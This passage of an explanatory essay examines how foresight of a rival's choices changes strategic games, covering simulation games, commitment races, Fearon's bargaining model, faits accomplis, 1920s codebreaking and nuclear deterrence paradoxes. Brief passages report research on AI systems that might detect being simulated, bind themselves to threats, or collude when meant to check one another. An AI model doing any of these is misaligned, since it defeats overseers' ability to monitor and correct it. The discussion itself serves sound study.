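If the fee drops to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that frequency depends on how tempting theft is to Bobble. But Bobble now steals only 1 per cent of the time. Alice's average gain rises to $23,750, and Bobble's stays at $25,000. If the fee rises above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears, since Alice would do better to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in most simulation games, as long as the price stays between certain thresholds, changing it alters only the simulated player's behaviour. If two states check each other's compliance with an arms treaty through expensive intelligence work, cheaper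 intelligence may thus reduce cheating without leading to more checks.

If simulating the other player would lower a player's payoff by more than the prediction could add, nobody simulates and the original game remains. If the act of simulating itself raises the simulator's payoff, the simulator always does it, and the other player in effect moves first. The simulator is then in the same position as Brams's superior being.

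### Who gains from simulation

Alice and Bobble both gain because the only obstacle was Alice's lack of trust in Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game of this type, apart from some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to any equilibrium of the original game, provided that simulating reduces Alice's payoff by a small enough amount. However, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) reports that the benefit disappears in a simple trust game if simulation reveals only the probability of each move rather than the move itself.

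In zero-sum games, simulation never hurts the simulator, whatever the fee. If the attacker at the two passes can learn where the guards are for a fee of 0.2, then in equilibrium the defender guards the richer northern pass 90 per cent of the time. The attacker looks half the time and otherwise goes south without looking. It averages 0.9 after the fee, compared with ⅔ when it could not look. It can't average less than ⅔ in equilibrium, because it can always decline to look and return to its old odds, which guarantee that average whatever the defender does. The predictor in Chicken lacks this protection because it can guarantee itself only 2.

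In a third type of game, only the simulated player gains. The following dispute has the same structure as one of the paper's abstract examples. A small state decides whether to fortify its border, and a large state decides whether to press a territorial claim. Fortifying lowers the small state's payoff by 1 whatever the large state does. The large state prefers to press its claim if the border is open and to hold back if it is fortified. If the large state must decide without knowing the small state's choice, the small state leaves the border open and the large state presses its claim, so the large state gets 2 and the small state gets 1. If the large state will know the choice, the small state fortifies and the large state holds back, so the small state gets 2 and the large state gets 1.

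The large state's foresight has made deterrence by denial work against it, because fortifications can deter an attacker only if it learns of them in time. This is one reason a weaker party might welcome a rival's excellent intelligence, at least about the weaker party's defences.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one person invites another to join a start-up that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison, so the first person would never try. But if he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and take her share. She foresees this and turns down the partnership, so neither earns the 100. A government that predicts others well might have similar trouble finding allies, since any partner with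 something to protect would be safer declining.

Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the players do best when simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. If there were no reduction, the simulator would take advantage of the other player, and if the reduction were too large, the other player would take advantage of the simulator.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that simulation is perfectly reliable, that only one player can do it, and that the simulated player cannot distinguish it from reality. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that a company could hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that a capable AI might realise it is being simulated. Predictions of human leaders are much further from the model, because no one has source code for simulating a leader.

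### Declining to look

The predictor loses in Chicken because its rival can count on it to foresee the rival's move, so it could try not to look. If the rival expects the predictor to drive straight without looking, the rival swerves. Because the rival is certain to swerve, the predictor has nothing to learn by looking. Kovařík and colleagues show that any equilibrium in which the players do not randomise remains an equilibrium when one player can simulate the other, even if simulation is free. Brams's paradox therefore depends on a predictor that cannot avoid foreseeing its rival's move.

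But this equilibrium is fragile. If there is even a small chance that the rival will go straight, looking is worthwhile when it carries no penalty, and the rival knows this. The equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random has the same weakness. Looking raises the predictor's average there from 2.5 points to 3, so drivers can keep choosing at random only if the penalty for looking is at least half a point.

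A state could in principle protect itself by making its own forecasts harder to obtain, for instance by closing the office that produces them. It would then have to convince its rival that no other office was doing the same work, which is very difficult to prove. As forecasts become easier to produce, promises not to consult them also become less believable.

### Commitment races

The predictor's other option is to commit first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, but its rival may try to do the same. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses the term "consequentialists" for agents that choose solely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does.

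*The Commitment Races problem* defines "first" by which agent learns about the other's commitment while it can still adapt, not by clock time. This puts a predictor that foresees moves at a disadvantage. Suppose it learns today that its rival will commit next month. If it treats that as settled, it gives way to a commitment the rival has not yet made. It can avoid this by committing today, but only if the rival will find out and still be willing to change its plans.

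If both commit before either learns what the other has done, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unreasonable demand, and when they meet years later, they are locked into a war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and neither can verify the other's demand until it has made its own. The two demands add up to 120 per cent of the resource, so they cannot both be met.

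Kokotajlo argues that the race penalises waiting, so even sensible agents who see this coming may not wait until they know more. Both sides would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other, so they may commit while they are still too ignorant to do it well. Making a commitment that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one does not necessarily help. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival who knew about this clause could exploit it by demanding more.

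Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that people have trouble binding themselves, whereas an AI could alter its own code, and that concern for reputation may restrain AIs less. He also notes that such fights do happen among people, especially under anarchy. States have no government above them, so international politics is closer to anarchy than everyday life is. But leaders can seldom bind themselves or their successors completely, so races between states may be less dangerous than races between machines. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was a big one.

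A commitment also has no effect on someone who never learns of it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel cannot sway an opponent wearing a blindfold. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) applied this idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposing that each party avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the scheme could stop a small overlap between two parties' demands from escalating into disaster.

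### Refusing to reward exploitation

A predictor can also look at its prediction without always giving way. Suppose it announces in Chicken that it will swerve if it foresees the rival swerving, but will swerve only 60 per cent of the time if it foresees the rival going straight. Going straight now gives the rival an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, while swerving gives it 3. The rival therefore swerves, and the predictor gets 3 instead of 2.

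The policy works as long as the predictor gives way less than two times in three. If a crash has a payoff of −95, refusing just over 1 per cent of the time is enough. The policy resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Brams (1983), in *Immortality and Incomprehensibility*, likewise observes that a superior being's seemingly arbitrary behaviour may come from a sensible decision to choose at random. In the game with the numbers, a predictor facing a demand for 9 could accept it slightly less than five times in nine, so that the person would average less than the 5 he could get by asking for an equal share.

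The policy has two parts, and both need to be credible. When the predictor foresees that the rival will go straight, it must risk a crash that it could avoid. When it foresees that the rival will swerve, it must pass up going straight and getting 4. If the rival expected the predictor to go straight in that case, the rival would get only 2 from swerving and would prefer to gamble on going straight. The policy also fails against a rival that goes straight whatever happens, because the predictor then averages 1.6 when it could get 2 by always swerving.

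So the predictor benefits from being predictable in one respect, because it needs its rival to understand its policy before the rival commits itself. Recent research on games in which the players can read each other supports this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses an action. Much of this research concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that defects unless it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, and nobody can exploit either of them.

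Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this as partly a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could collude.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short written strategies instead of code. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. A language model worked out what each strategy implied. Of the nine strategies in the tournament, the best was to share with anyone who would share in return, and the worst was always to take. Players gained about five times as much from being shared with as they gave up by sharing, so a player with a bad reputation lost a lot. Glass's motivating example is an advanced species that can read a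 weaker one's intentions, but in his game the strong player's own strategy is open to everyone it will later depend on. A predictor whose rivals cannot read its strategy does not face this pressure to share.

Two sides that understand each other can still disagree about what a fair demand is. Suppose the first side thinks a fair share for the second is 5 out of 10, while the second thinks it is 6. If the first accepts a demand for 6 slightly less than five times in six, and the second insists on 6 as a matter of principle, their talks will fail about one time in six, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

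The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to limit the damage from such failures through "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties typically make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were still as harmful as before. In Chicken, the drivers could fit cushioned bumpers and promise to drive as cautiously as before, without having to agree on what is fair.

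A driver with a cushioned bumper is more tempted to go straight, so each side will agree to cushioned bumpers only if it trusts the other not to raise its demands. In one version, an agent adopts an additional goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of something it cares about more. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this arguably works only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. If so, agents have one more reason to commit early.

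## What happens when one side knows how far the other can be pushed

Each driver in Chicken has only two choices, but a state that wants something from a neighbour can usually choose how much to demand. The neighbour's breaking point is the largest demand it will accept without a fight. A challenger that knows this point can demand exactly that much. Understanding why states fight wars helps show whether such knowledge makes war more or less likely.

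### Why states fight costly wars

Wars kill people and use up money, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the settlement they will eventually reach. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

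More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A would win, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between

*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

This is the bargaining range, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example. If A becomes stronger, the range moves in its favour but stays just as wide. Such deals exist as long as war is costly, the states can divide what they disagree over, and neither side likes gambling with it.

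Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments may still miss such a deal. A state may be unable to commit to keeping it, for instance when it is growing stronger and will soon be able to demand more. The two sides may also lack the information to find it, because each government knows things about its own army and willingness to fight that its rival does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them to get better terms.

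In Fearon's simplest model, a challenger changes the status quo and a defender must either accept the change or go to war. If the challenger knows everything about the defender, it takes the most the defender will give up without fighting, and there is no war. In the $100 example, it takes $70. That outcome depends on the challenger's power to present a final choice as well as on its knowledge. A defender that could make the last offer might keep more.

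Gartzke (1999) extended Fearon's argument in *War Is in the Error Term*. If both sides can see that one of them is stronger or cares more, they adjust the deal to reflect it, so that fact can't explain why they fight. War must come from whatever they failed to foresee. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who allows for wind and distance but still misses because of something peculiar to that shot. The "error term" in his title is the statistical name for whatever a model leaves unexplained. He expected researchers to become fairly good at predicting crises but hardly better than chance at predicting which crises would turn into wars.

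His limit applies to observers who know no more than the governments involved. He allows that someone with access to each side's private information might be able to predict wars. But if the challenger had that information, it would lower any demand that would otherwise start a war, so its skill would show up mostly as fewer wars.

### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented. A challenger can demand any share of a disputed province, from 0 to 1, and the defender's breaking point is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. If the demand is higher than the breaking point, the defender fights. The challenger's losses from the war equal 0.5, and on average the border stays where it was.

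Suppose the challenger knows these odds and nothing else. If it demands *x*, it gains *x* with probability 1 − *x* and loses 0.5 with probability *x*. Its average result is

*x*(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x* − *x*²,

which is highest when *x* is 0.25. So it demands a quarter of the province. War follows a quarter of the time, and the defender cedes 0.19 on average.

With perfect foresight, the challenger demands exactly the defender's breaking point, so there is no war and the defender cedes 0.5 on average. This peace is no better for the defender than war, because at its breaking point it loses as much by giving way as by fighting. The defender's average loss, including losses from war as well as ceded land, rises from 0.22 to 0.5, while the challenger's average gain rises from 0.06 to 0.5. Most of the challenger's increase comes from the defender's added losses, and the rest comes from avoiding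 wars.

If the challenger would lose 1 in a war instead of 0.5, its average result without foresight is −*x*², so it does best to demand nothing. Even a defender that would have ceded almost the whole province is safe, because the challenger cannot tell it from one that would fight over a single village. Perfect foresight removes that protection, and the defender again cedes 0.5 on average. The size of the loss from war no longer matters, because the challenger never provokes a war.

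Foresight can be far from perfect and still change the result. Suppose a spy can tell the challenger only whether a defender's breaking point is above or below 0.5. The challenger then demands 0.5 from the defenders that are certain to accept and leaves the others alone.

| What the challenger knows | If war costs it 0.5 | If war costs it 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | War 25% of the time; defender cedes 0.19 on average | No war; defender cedes nothing |
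| Whether the breaking point is above or below 0.5 | No war; defender cedes 0.25 on average | No war; defender cedes 0.25 on average |
| The exact breaking point | No war; defender cedes 0.5 on average | No war; defender cedes 0.5 on average |

The firmer defenders gain from the spy's report because they no longer face any demand. Only defenders with breaking points above 0.5 lose from it.

A challenger that trusts its forecast too much can do worse than it would without one. Suppose its estimate of the other side's breaking point can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that it loses 0.5 in a war. If it demands 0.1 less than the estimate, it never has to fight and still gains about 0.4 on average. If it treats the estimate as exact, it demands too much half the time, which leads to war, and it loses slightly more from these wars than it gains from concessions.

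The illustration is a special case of Fearon's model. Gartzke had worked through a similar example, in which the challenger appeared to face a 50 per cent chance of war. In *Testing War in the Error Term* (2003), Damon Coletta and Gartzke corrected the calculation, which had left out the challenger's own costs of fighting. If $100 is at stake, each side is equally likely to win, and war would cost the challenger $20 and the defender anywhere from $0 to $50, the challenger should demand $65, not $75, and the chance of war is 30 per cent. If war would cost the challenger $50, it should demand no more than half the stake.

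All of this assumes that the defender has a breaking point for the challenger to discover. Governments may not know their breaking point until a crisis forces them to decide. Few people in Washington in early 1950 could have said with confidence that the United States would fight for South Korea, so even a perfect record of what American leaders thought then might have misled North Korea.

### Salami tactics and seizures of territory

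A challenger can also take what it wants in small pieces, which strategists call salami tactics. Schelling illustrated this with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade, and no single step seems worth a punishment.

Taking a province in small slices works best against a defender that judges each slice by itself. If such a defender would fight over the loss of 10% of the province at once, a challenger that knows this can take 9% a year and hold 99% after 11 years. A defender that foresaw the whole series would compare war with losing the province, and might well fight over the first slice.

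Without foresight, a challenger that takes territory in slices is searching for the defender's breaking point, which can be riskier than making one demand. Suppose the challenger would lose 0.5 from a war, the defender adds up its losses, and the challenger keeps its earlier slices if war breaks out over the latest one. The challenger then does best to continue until it holds half the province, and war breaks out half the time. With foresight, it can take the same slices and stop just before the one that would start a war. War on the Rocks describes repeated probes against the US–South Korean alliance as an attempt to do this, since they are scaled to stay below the allies' threshold for retaliation.

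In a fait accompli, the challenger seizes something in one step, and the defender must either accept the loss or fight to reverse it. Fearon's simplest model describes this situation. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats crises as contests between challengers looking for gains they can seize and defenders drawing red lines to stop them. Altman's later book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman finds that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas challengers now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war.

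Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the usual example of a successful fait accompli. In the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, a speaker puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 led to a war with Britain, which Argentina lost. In both cases the challenger moved first, so its success depended on predicting how the other side would react.

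Altman finds that miscalculated seizures of territory sparked many of the wars since 1945. Better foresight should therefore prevent some such wars, but it should also encourage seizures that challengers now avoid because they are unsure of the response. The effect may be smaller than the illustration suggests, since Altman also finds that many land grabs had more to do with image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. A government with such motives may give less weight to a forecast of the response. The record of small seizures is also a poor guide to an invasion of Taiwan or the Baltic states because, as War on the Rocks points out, that would mean conquering a whole country.

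In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman argues that tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and cites West Berlin as a precedent. Tripwires are small forces whose presence commits their own country to fight, like the American troops in Cold War Europe. If a tripwire really does commit the defender, it lowers the defender's breaking point, so it should deter even a challenger that can read breaking points perfectly. Altman warns that putting a tripwire in place can provoke the other side, and that troops from a lesser ally may not be enough.

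### Bluffs and costly signals

A defender that expects a demand can announce that it will fight, but Fearon shows why this may achieve nothing. In the province example, a defender with a breaking point of 0.8 would save 0.6 if it could pass for one with a breaking point of 0.2. If words alone could achieve this, every defender would use them, so the challenger learns nothing from them.

A signal is more convincing if a less determined state would be unwilling to copy it. Governments can mobilise troops, station them abroad, sign alliances or make public promises that would hurt them politically at home if broken. The signals that best distinguish determined states from bluffers often create a real danger of war, because determined states fear that danger less. States may therefore risk a war they want to avoid to show that they aren't bluffing.

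The crisis of July 1914 shows how hard it can be to get a true warning across. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Germany's leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it was true, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor also hid his country's intentions by pretending to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

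If Germany had been able to foresee how Russia and Britain would react in 1914, it might have restrained Austria. It would not have needed to judge whether their warnings were sincere, and Russia would not have needed to mobilise to prove that they were. Such foresight makes bluffs useless, but it also means that states willing to fight don't have to take expensive and dangerous steps to prove it.

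Knowing how far the other side can be pushed does not help if its limit is based on a mistaken belief. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew Russia's strengths and weaknesses in the region very well, while Russia badly underestimated the Japanese army. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of victory at about even. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win and that Japan would not dare to attack, so they refused to compromise.

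In terms of the $100 example, war was worth $30 to Japan. If Russia thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would have valued war at $75 and left Japan no more than $25. Japan could have known exactly how much Russia would concede and still preferred to fight. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and a state that reveals its plans to prove its strength loses some of that strength.

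Fearon notes that leaders could in principle learn about a rival's military strength from its refusal to back down. Russia, for example, could have taken Japan's refusal as a sign that the Japanese army might be better than Russia thought. But Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way, although they often revised their views of a rival's resolve. Wars that start because one side misjudges the other's military strength may therefore still happen, however well one side can predict the other.

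### The Washington Naval Conference

The clearest historical case of one side learning how far the other could be pushed is the Washington Naval Conference, which opened on 12 November 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were trying to agree on limits for their largest warships. Japan insisted on seven tons for every ten allowed to each of the other two, while the Americans wanted to hold it to six.

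In New York, a small secret office under the codebreaker Herbert Yardley was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an article from the US National Security Agency, describes the telegram Yardley considered the most important his office ever handled. Tokyo sent it on 28 November, and his staff had decoded and translated it by 2 December. In it, Tokyo told its delegates that Japan wished to avoid a clash with Britain and America, and that if pressed they could accept a ratio of 5:5:3, or six tons for Japan to every ten for each of the other two. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. Yardley, a keen poker player, compared it to playing after seeing the opponent's hidden card.

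Reading an order that Tokyo had already given was detection rather than prediction, but it showed Hughes how Japan would respond to pressure he had not yet applied. As in the illustration, the two sides reached an agreement at the weaker side's limit.

It is less clear how much the telegram changed. Hughes might have held out for 5:5:3 anyway, and a Japanese government so anxious to avoid a clash might have given way just as soon. Japan also got treaty limits on new fortifications on many Pacific islands in return. The NSA article opens with a warning that its story may be only 80 per cent true because of incomplete records and faulty memories.

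The same office helped Hughes in a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where several undersea cables met. NSA's *Yardley and Yap* reports that the decoded telegrams showed Japan was eager to settle as long as the United States respected its mandate over the island. They also showed that Britain and France were starting to abandon Japan. Hughes now knew which concession Japan cared about, and it was one he could make. He accepted the mandate and got what he wanted on the cable to Guam.

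In intercepted telegrams from the London naval talks of 1930, published by Aberystwyth University, the Japanese Admiralty demanded firmness in the opening weeks, but near the end the delegation in London signalled that it was willing to compromise. Different parts of the government had different breaking points, so a codebreaker who had read only the Admiralty's telegram would have overestimated how hard Japan would resist.

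Hughes's advantage also depended on Japan not knowing about it. If Tokyo had known that the Americans were reading its telegrams, it could have sent one forbidding the delegates to go below seven tons and delivered the real instructions by hand.

### Ambiguity and red lines

Governments sometimes deliberately leave unclear what they would fight over. The United States, for example, has long declined to say definitely whether it would defend Taiwan. In the illustration, such ambiguity deters every demand when the challenger would lose 1 from a war. This works only if the challenger thinks the defender might fight over very little. If the challenger knew that the defender's breaking point was at least 0.3, it could safely demand 0.3 however terrible a war would be.

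A public red line can create the same opening by showing a challenger how far it may go. In a paper for Air University (2021), Major John LaMonica cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that an attacker who knows too much can "design around" the defender's policy. One of LaMonica's cases is the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along its border with Germany. The Germans knew the line in detail and sent their main attack around it in 1940.

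The case for clear red lines is that ambiguity causes some wars. In the illustration, when war costs the challenger 0.5, every war involves a defender with a breaking point below 0.25, and the challenger would have demanded less if it had known that breaking point. The United States was in roughly the defender's position over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. LaMonica also cites formal work by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, who found that uncertainty about military strength generally makes war more likely. But Sartori told him that their models did not allow for an attacker using what it learned to counter the defence.

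Secrecy about weapons can be just as dangerous. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships used practice depth charges and grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo, so the weapon could not deter them. The captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for launch, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it. A forecaster who assumed the submarine had its normal armament could easily have also been wrong about how the crew would react.

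Whether a state wants others to know its limits depends on how firm it is. A defender that would fight over even a small loss is better off if a cautious challenger knows this, while one that would concede a great deal is better off if the challenger is unsure. A challenger that predicts well therefore helps the firm defender and hurts the less firm one. Without such foresight, a firm defender may struggle to show that it is firm, because a less firm one can draw the same red line. Altman's slides accordingly call a clear declared policy "no panacea" against faits accomplis.

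A defender can also be clear about some things and vague about others. Vicki Bier and her colleagues, whose work LaMonica discusses, found that partial secrecy can deter better than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. A government might publish how much it spends on air defence but hide where the gaps are. The spending figure would no longer deter an attacker that could find the gaps.

### Trusting the forecast more than the signal

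Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute worries that China or North Korea might discount American warnings, and even military moves, if their planners believe that AI can predict what the United States will do. He points to a December 2023 paper in which a Chinese military research team described experiments with commercial language models as a way to outwit opposing forces. He leaves open whether AI forecasts would strengthen or weaken deterrence. Accurate forecasts might strengthen it by giving a true picture of the danger, while bad ones might give a government false confidence that it had found a safe way to take what it wanted.

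Suppose states that will fight mobilise in a crisis four times as often as states that are bluffing. A challenger that initially thinks the defender is equally likely to fight or give way should raise its estimate of the chance of a fight from 50 to 80 per cent when it sees a mobilisation. If the challenger has a forecasting system that predicts with 95 per cent confidence that the defender will give way, and it trusts that figure, it will raise its estimate only from 5 to 17 per cent. But if the prediction deserves only 70 per cent confidence, the estimate should rise from 30 to 63 per cent, and the challenger will think war unlikely when it is probable.

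A better system would take the mobilisation into account and revise its forecast, so the danger comes mainly from governments that treat an early forecast as final. A defender facing such a government has to overcome its confidence in the forecast, whether or not that confidence is justified. To raise the confident challenger's estimate that the defender is firm to even odds, the defender would need a signal that firm states send 19 times as often as bluffers. Few signals are that convincing, and most of those would bring both sides much closer to war.

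## Threats that no one would want to carry out

A mobilisation can convince a challenger because some states really would rather fight than give way. Threats of nuclear retaliation raise a further problem. After a devastating attack, even a very determined leader might see nothing to gain from destroying the attacker's cities. An attacker that could foresee this would have nothing to fear. The argument has four premises:

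1. Retaliation after a devastating attack would gain the defender nothing.
2. A rational leader would therefore not retaliate.
3. The attacker can predict this.
4. An attacker that expects no retaliation is not deterred by the threat of it.

If all four premises are true, backward induction shows that the threat cannot deter. Without the third premise, a leader who would never retaliate can still deter an attack by seeming willing to.

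The attacker has to be very sure of its prediction. Suppose it expects to gain 10 from a surprise attack and would lose 1,000 if the defender retaliated. A retaliation probability above 1 per cent would deter it, so it must be at least 99 per cent confident that the defender's leader will hold back. By the usual statistical standard, showing that a predictor is that accurate would take 299 correct predictions in a row, and no leader has ever faced this choice. An attacker might still believe that its predictions were that accurate. The philosophers who worked on the problem mostly assumed that bluffing would fail and looked for a different answer.

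### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A sincere threat would very likely work, but the enemy would probably see through a bluff. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. If the enemy attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

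Kavka drew three paradoxes from this case. It would be right for the nation's leader to intend something that would be wrong to do, because forming the intention would probably save millions of lives without killing anyone. But a leader who is both rational and moral cannot form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. So it might be right for her to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that would make her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. By the same reasoning, it might be wrong for an already vengeful leader to reform.

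The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that because using the weapons would be wrong, intending to use them is wrong too. Kavka replied that this ignores the effects of the intention itself. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention succeeds when the act never happens. Kavka accepted the second premise for a leader who stays rational and moral, but avoided the conclusion by supposing that the leader could change.

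Kavka thought few real situations would be like this, because bluffing is usually a promising option. A bluff may fail if the defender is a poor liar or has to decide as a group, or if the opponent is shrewd and knows the defender well. A good predictor is that kind of opponent, so these situations would become more common as prediction improved.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, found the same difficulty in a case with no enemy and no deaths. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has this intention, and if she does, she will be paid by ten the next morning, whether or not she later drinks the toxin. The contract forbids using hypnosis or arranging outside incentives, such as a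 penalty for not drinking.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a woman will be paid $1 million if a brain scanner finds at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, which she would gladly accept for the money. But by the afternoon, drinking it can no longer affect whether she is paid, and she knows this at midnight. If she expects to change her mind, she does not really intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. An attacker that can read a leader's intentions plays the same role as the scanner. The leader has excellent reasons to intend to retaliate, but no reason to do it once the attack has happened.

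If the scanner is less accurate, lying becomes more attractive. Wapner (2024) analyses the puzzle with a fallible lie detector, and cites estimates that current methods are 70 to 80 per cent accurate. At 80 per cent, she earns $800,000 on average if her intention is sincere and $200,000 if she lies. Being sincere is worth $600,000 more, less whatever she would pay to avoid the illness. At 50 per cent, she earns the same on average whether she is sincere or lying.

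### Gauthier and the rationality of keeping a threat

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the second premise. As Parfit (2001) summarises his view, a disposition is rational if we can expect to be best off having it, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. A disposition to retaliate would probably prevent the attack, so having it is rational. In 1984 Gauthier concluded that retaliating would be rational too, even when it no longer served a purpose. If a leader reasoned this way, an attacker that could predict the leader would foresee retaliation and hold back.

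In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) discusses an objection to Gauthier by Mark Vorobej. Before an attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate because this may prevent the attack, but afterwards that benefit is gone and it is best to be disposed not to retaliate. Gauthier could answer that a leader who would switch cannot deter anyone, so it is best to be someone who does not reconsider. But once the attack has happened, it is also best to stop being that sort of person. MacIntosh finds the objection compelling, although he thinks retaliation can be rational for another reason. He argues that it is rational for a leader's preferences to change if she would do better with different ones, so she should come to prefer retaliating. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh counts the change as rational.

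Gauthier had changed his mind about deterrence by the time he wrote *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994). His test there is whether someone who carries out an intention ends up better off than if she had never committed herself. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because $1 million and a day's illness are better than neither, so Gauthier thinks it rational to drink it. Retaliating after a nuclear threat has failed does not pass, because the leader ends up worse off than if she had made no threat, suffered the same attack and held back.

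Newcomb's problem helps show why the two cases differ. A being that predicts choices offers a person two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the being predicted that she would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. *What Does Newcomb's Paradox Teach Us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) traces the disagreement over what she should do to two incompatible readings of the problem. In the first, the being's prediction tends to match whatever she chooses, so taking only box B earns her more on average if the being is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In the second, her choice is independent of the prediction, so taking both boxes always earns her $1,000 more.

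A person who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem can hope to find the million inside. A leader who has been attacked already knows that her threat has failed, like someone who can see that box B is empty. If the attacker predicted perfectly and feared retaliation enough, it would never attack a leader who was truly disposed to retaliate, so she would never have to decide whether to do it. But an imperfect predictor might attack her by mistake. Under Gauthier's earlier view, she should then kill millions of people for the sake of deterrence that had already failed.

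Gauthier thinks that some threats can be rational as part of a policy. A firm might punish every competitor that cuts prices, even when this loses money, because the policy as a whole is profitable. But he argues that no rational policy can include an "apocalyptic threat", one whose failure would bring a greater loss than the whole policy could gain. The threat of an all-out nuclear exchange is an obvious example. A rational person could not sincerely make such a threat, however much she would benefit from being able to.

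### Lewis on what a leader could know

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to carry it out. He saw no contradiction in this, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual American policy, because nobody could know that the first premise was true. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions, but much less about how much of the country was left or what the enemy could still do. A counterattack might be useless, but it might also destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or help stop the war.

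Lewis thought a leader who would retaliate only when it seemed right would still be frightening enough to deter an attack, because even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else. Kavka and Kenny objected that such limited threats depend on a further threat to answer an all-out attack in kind, and that carrying out this threat could only be revenge. Lewis replied that a country under all-out attack could not tell that the attack was all-out, so its leader might retaliate in the hope of doing some good, even if it was in fact too late to do any.

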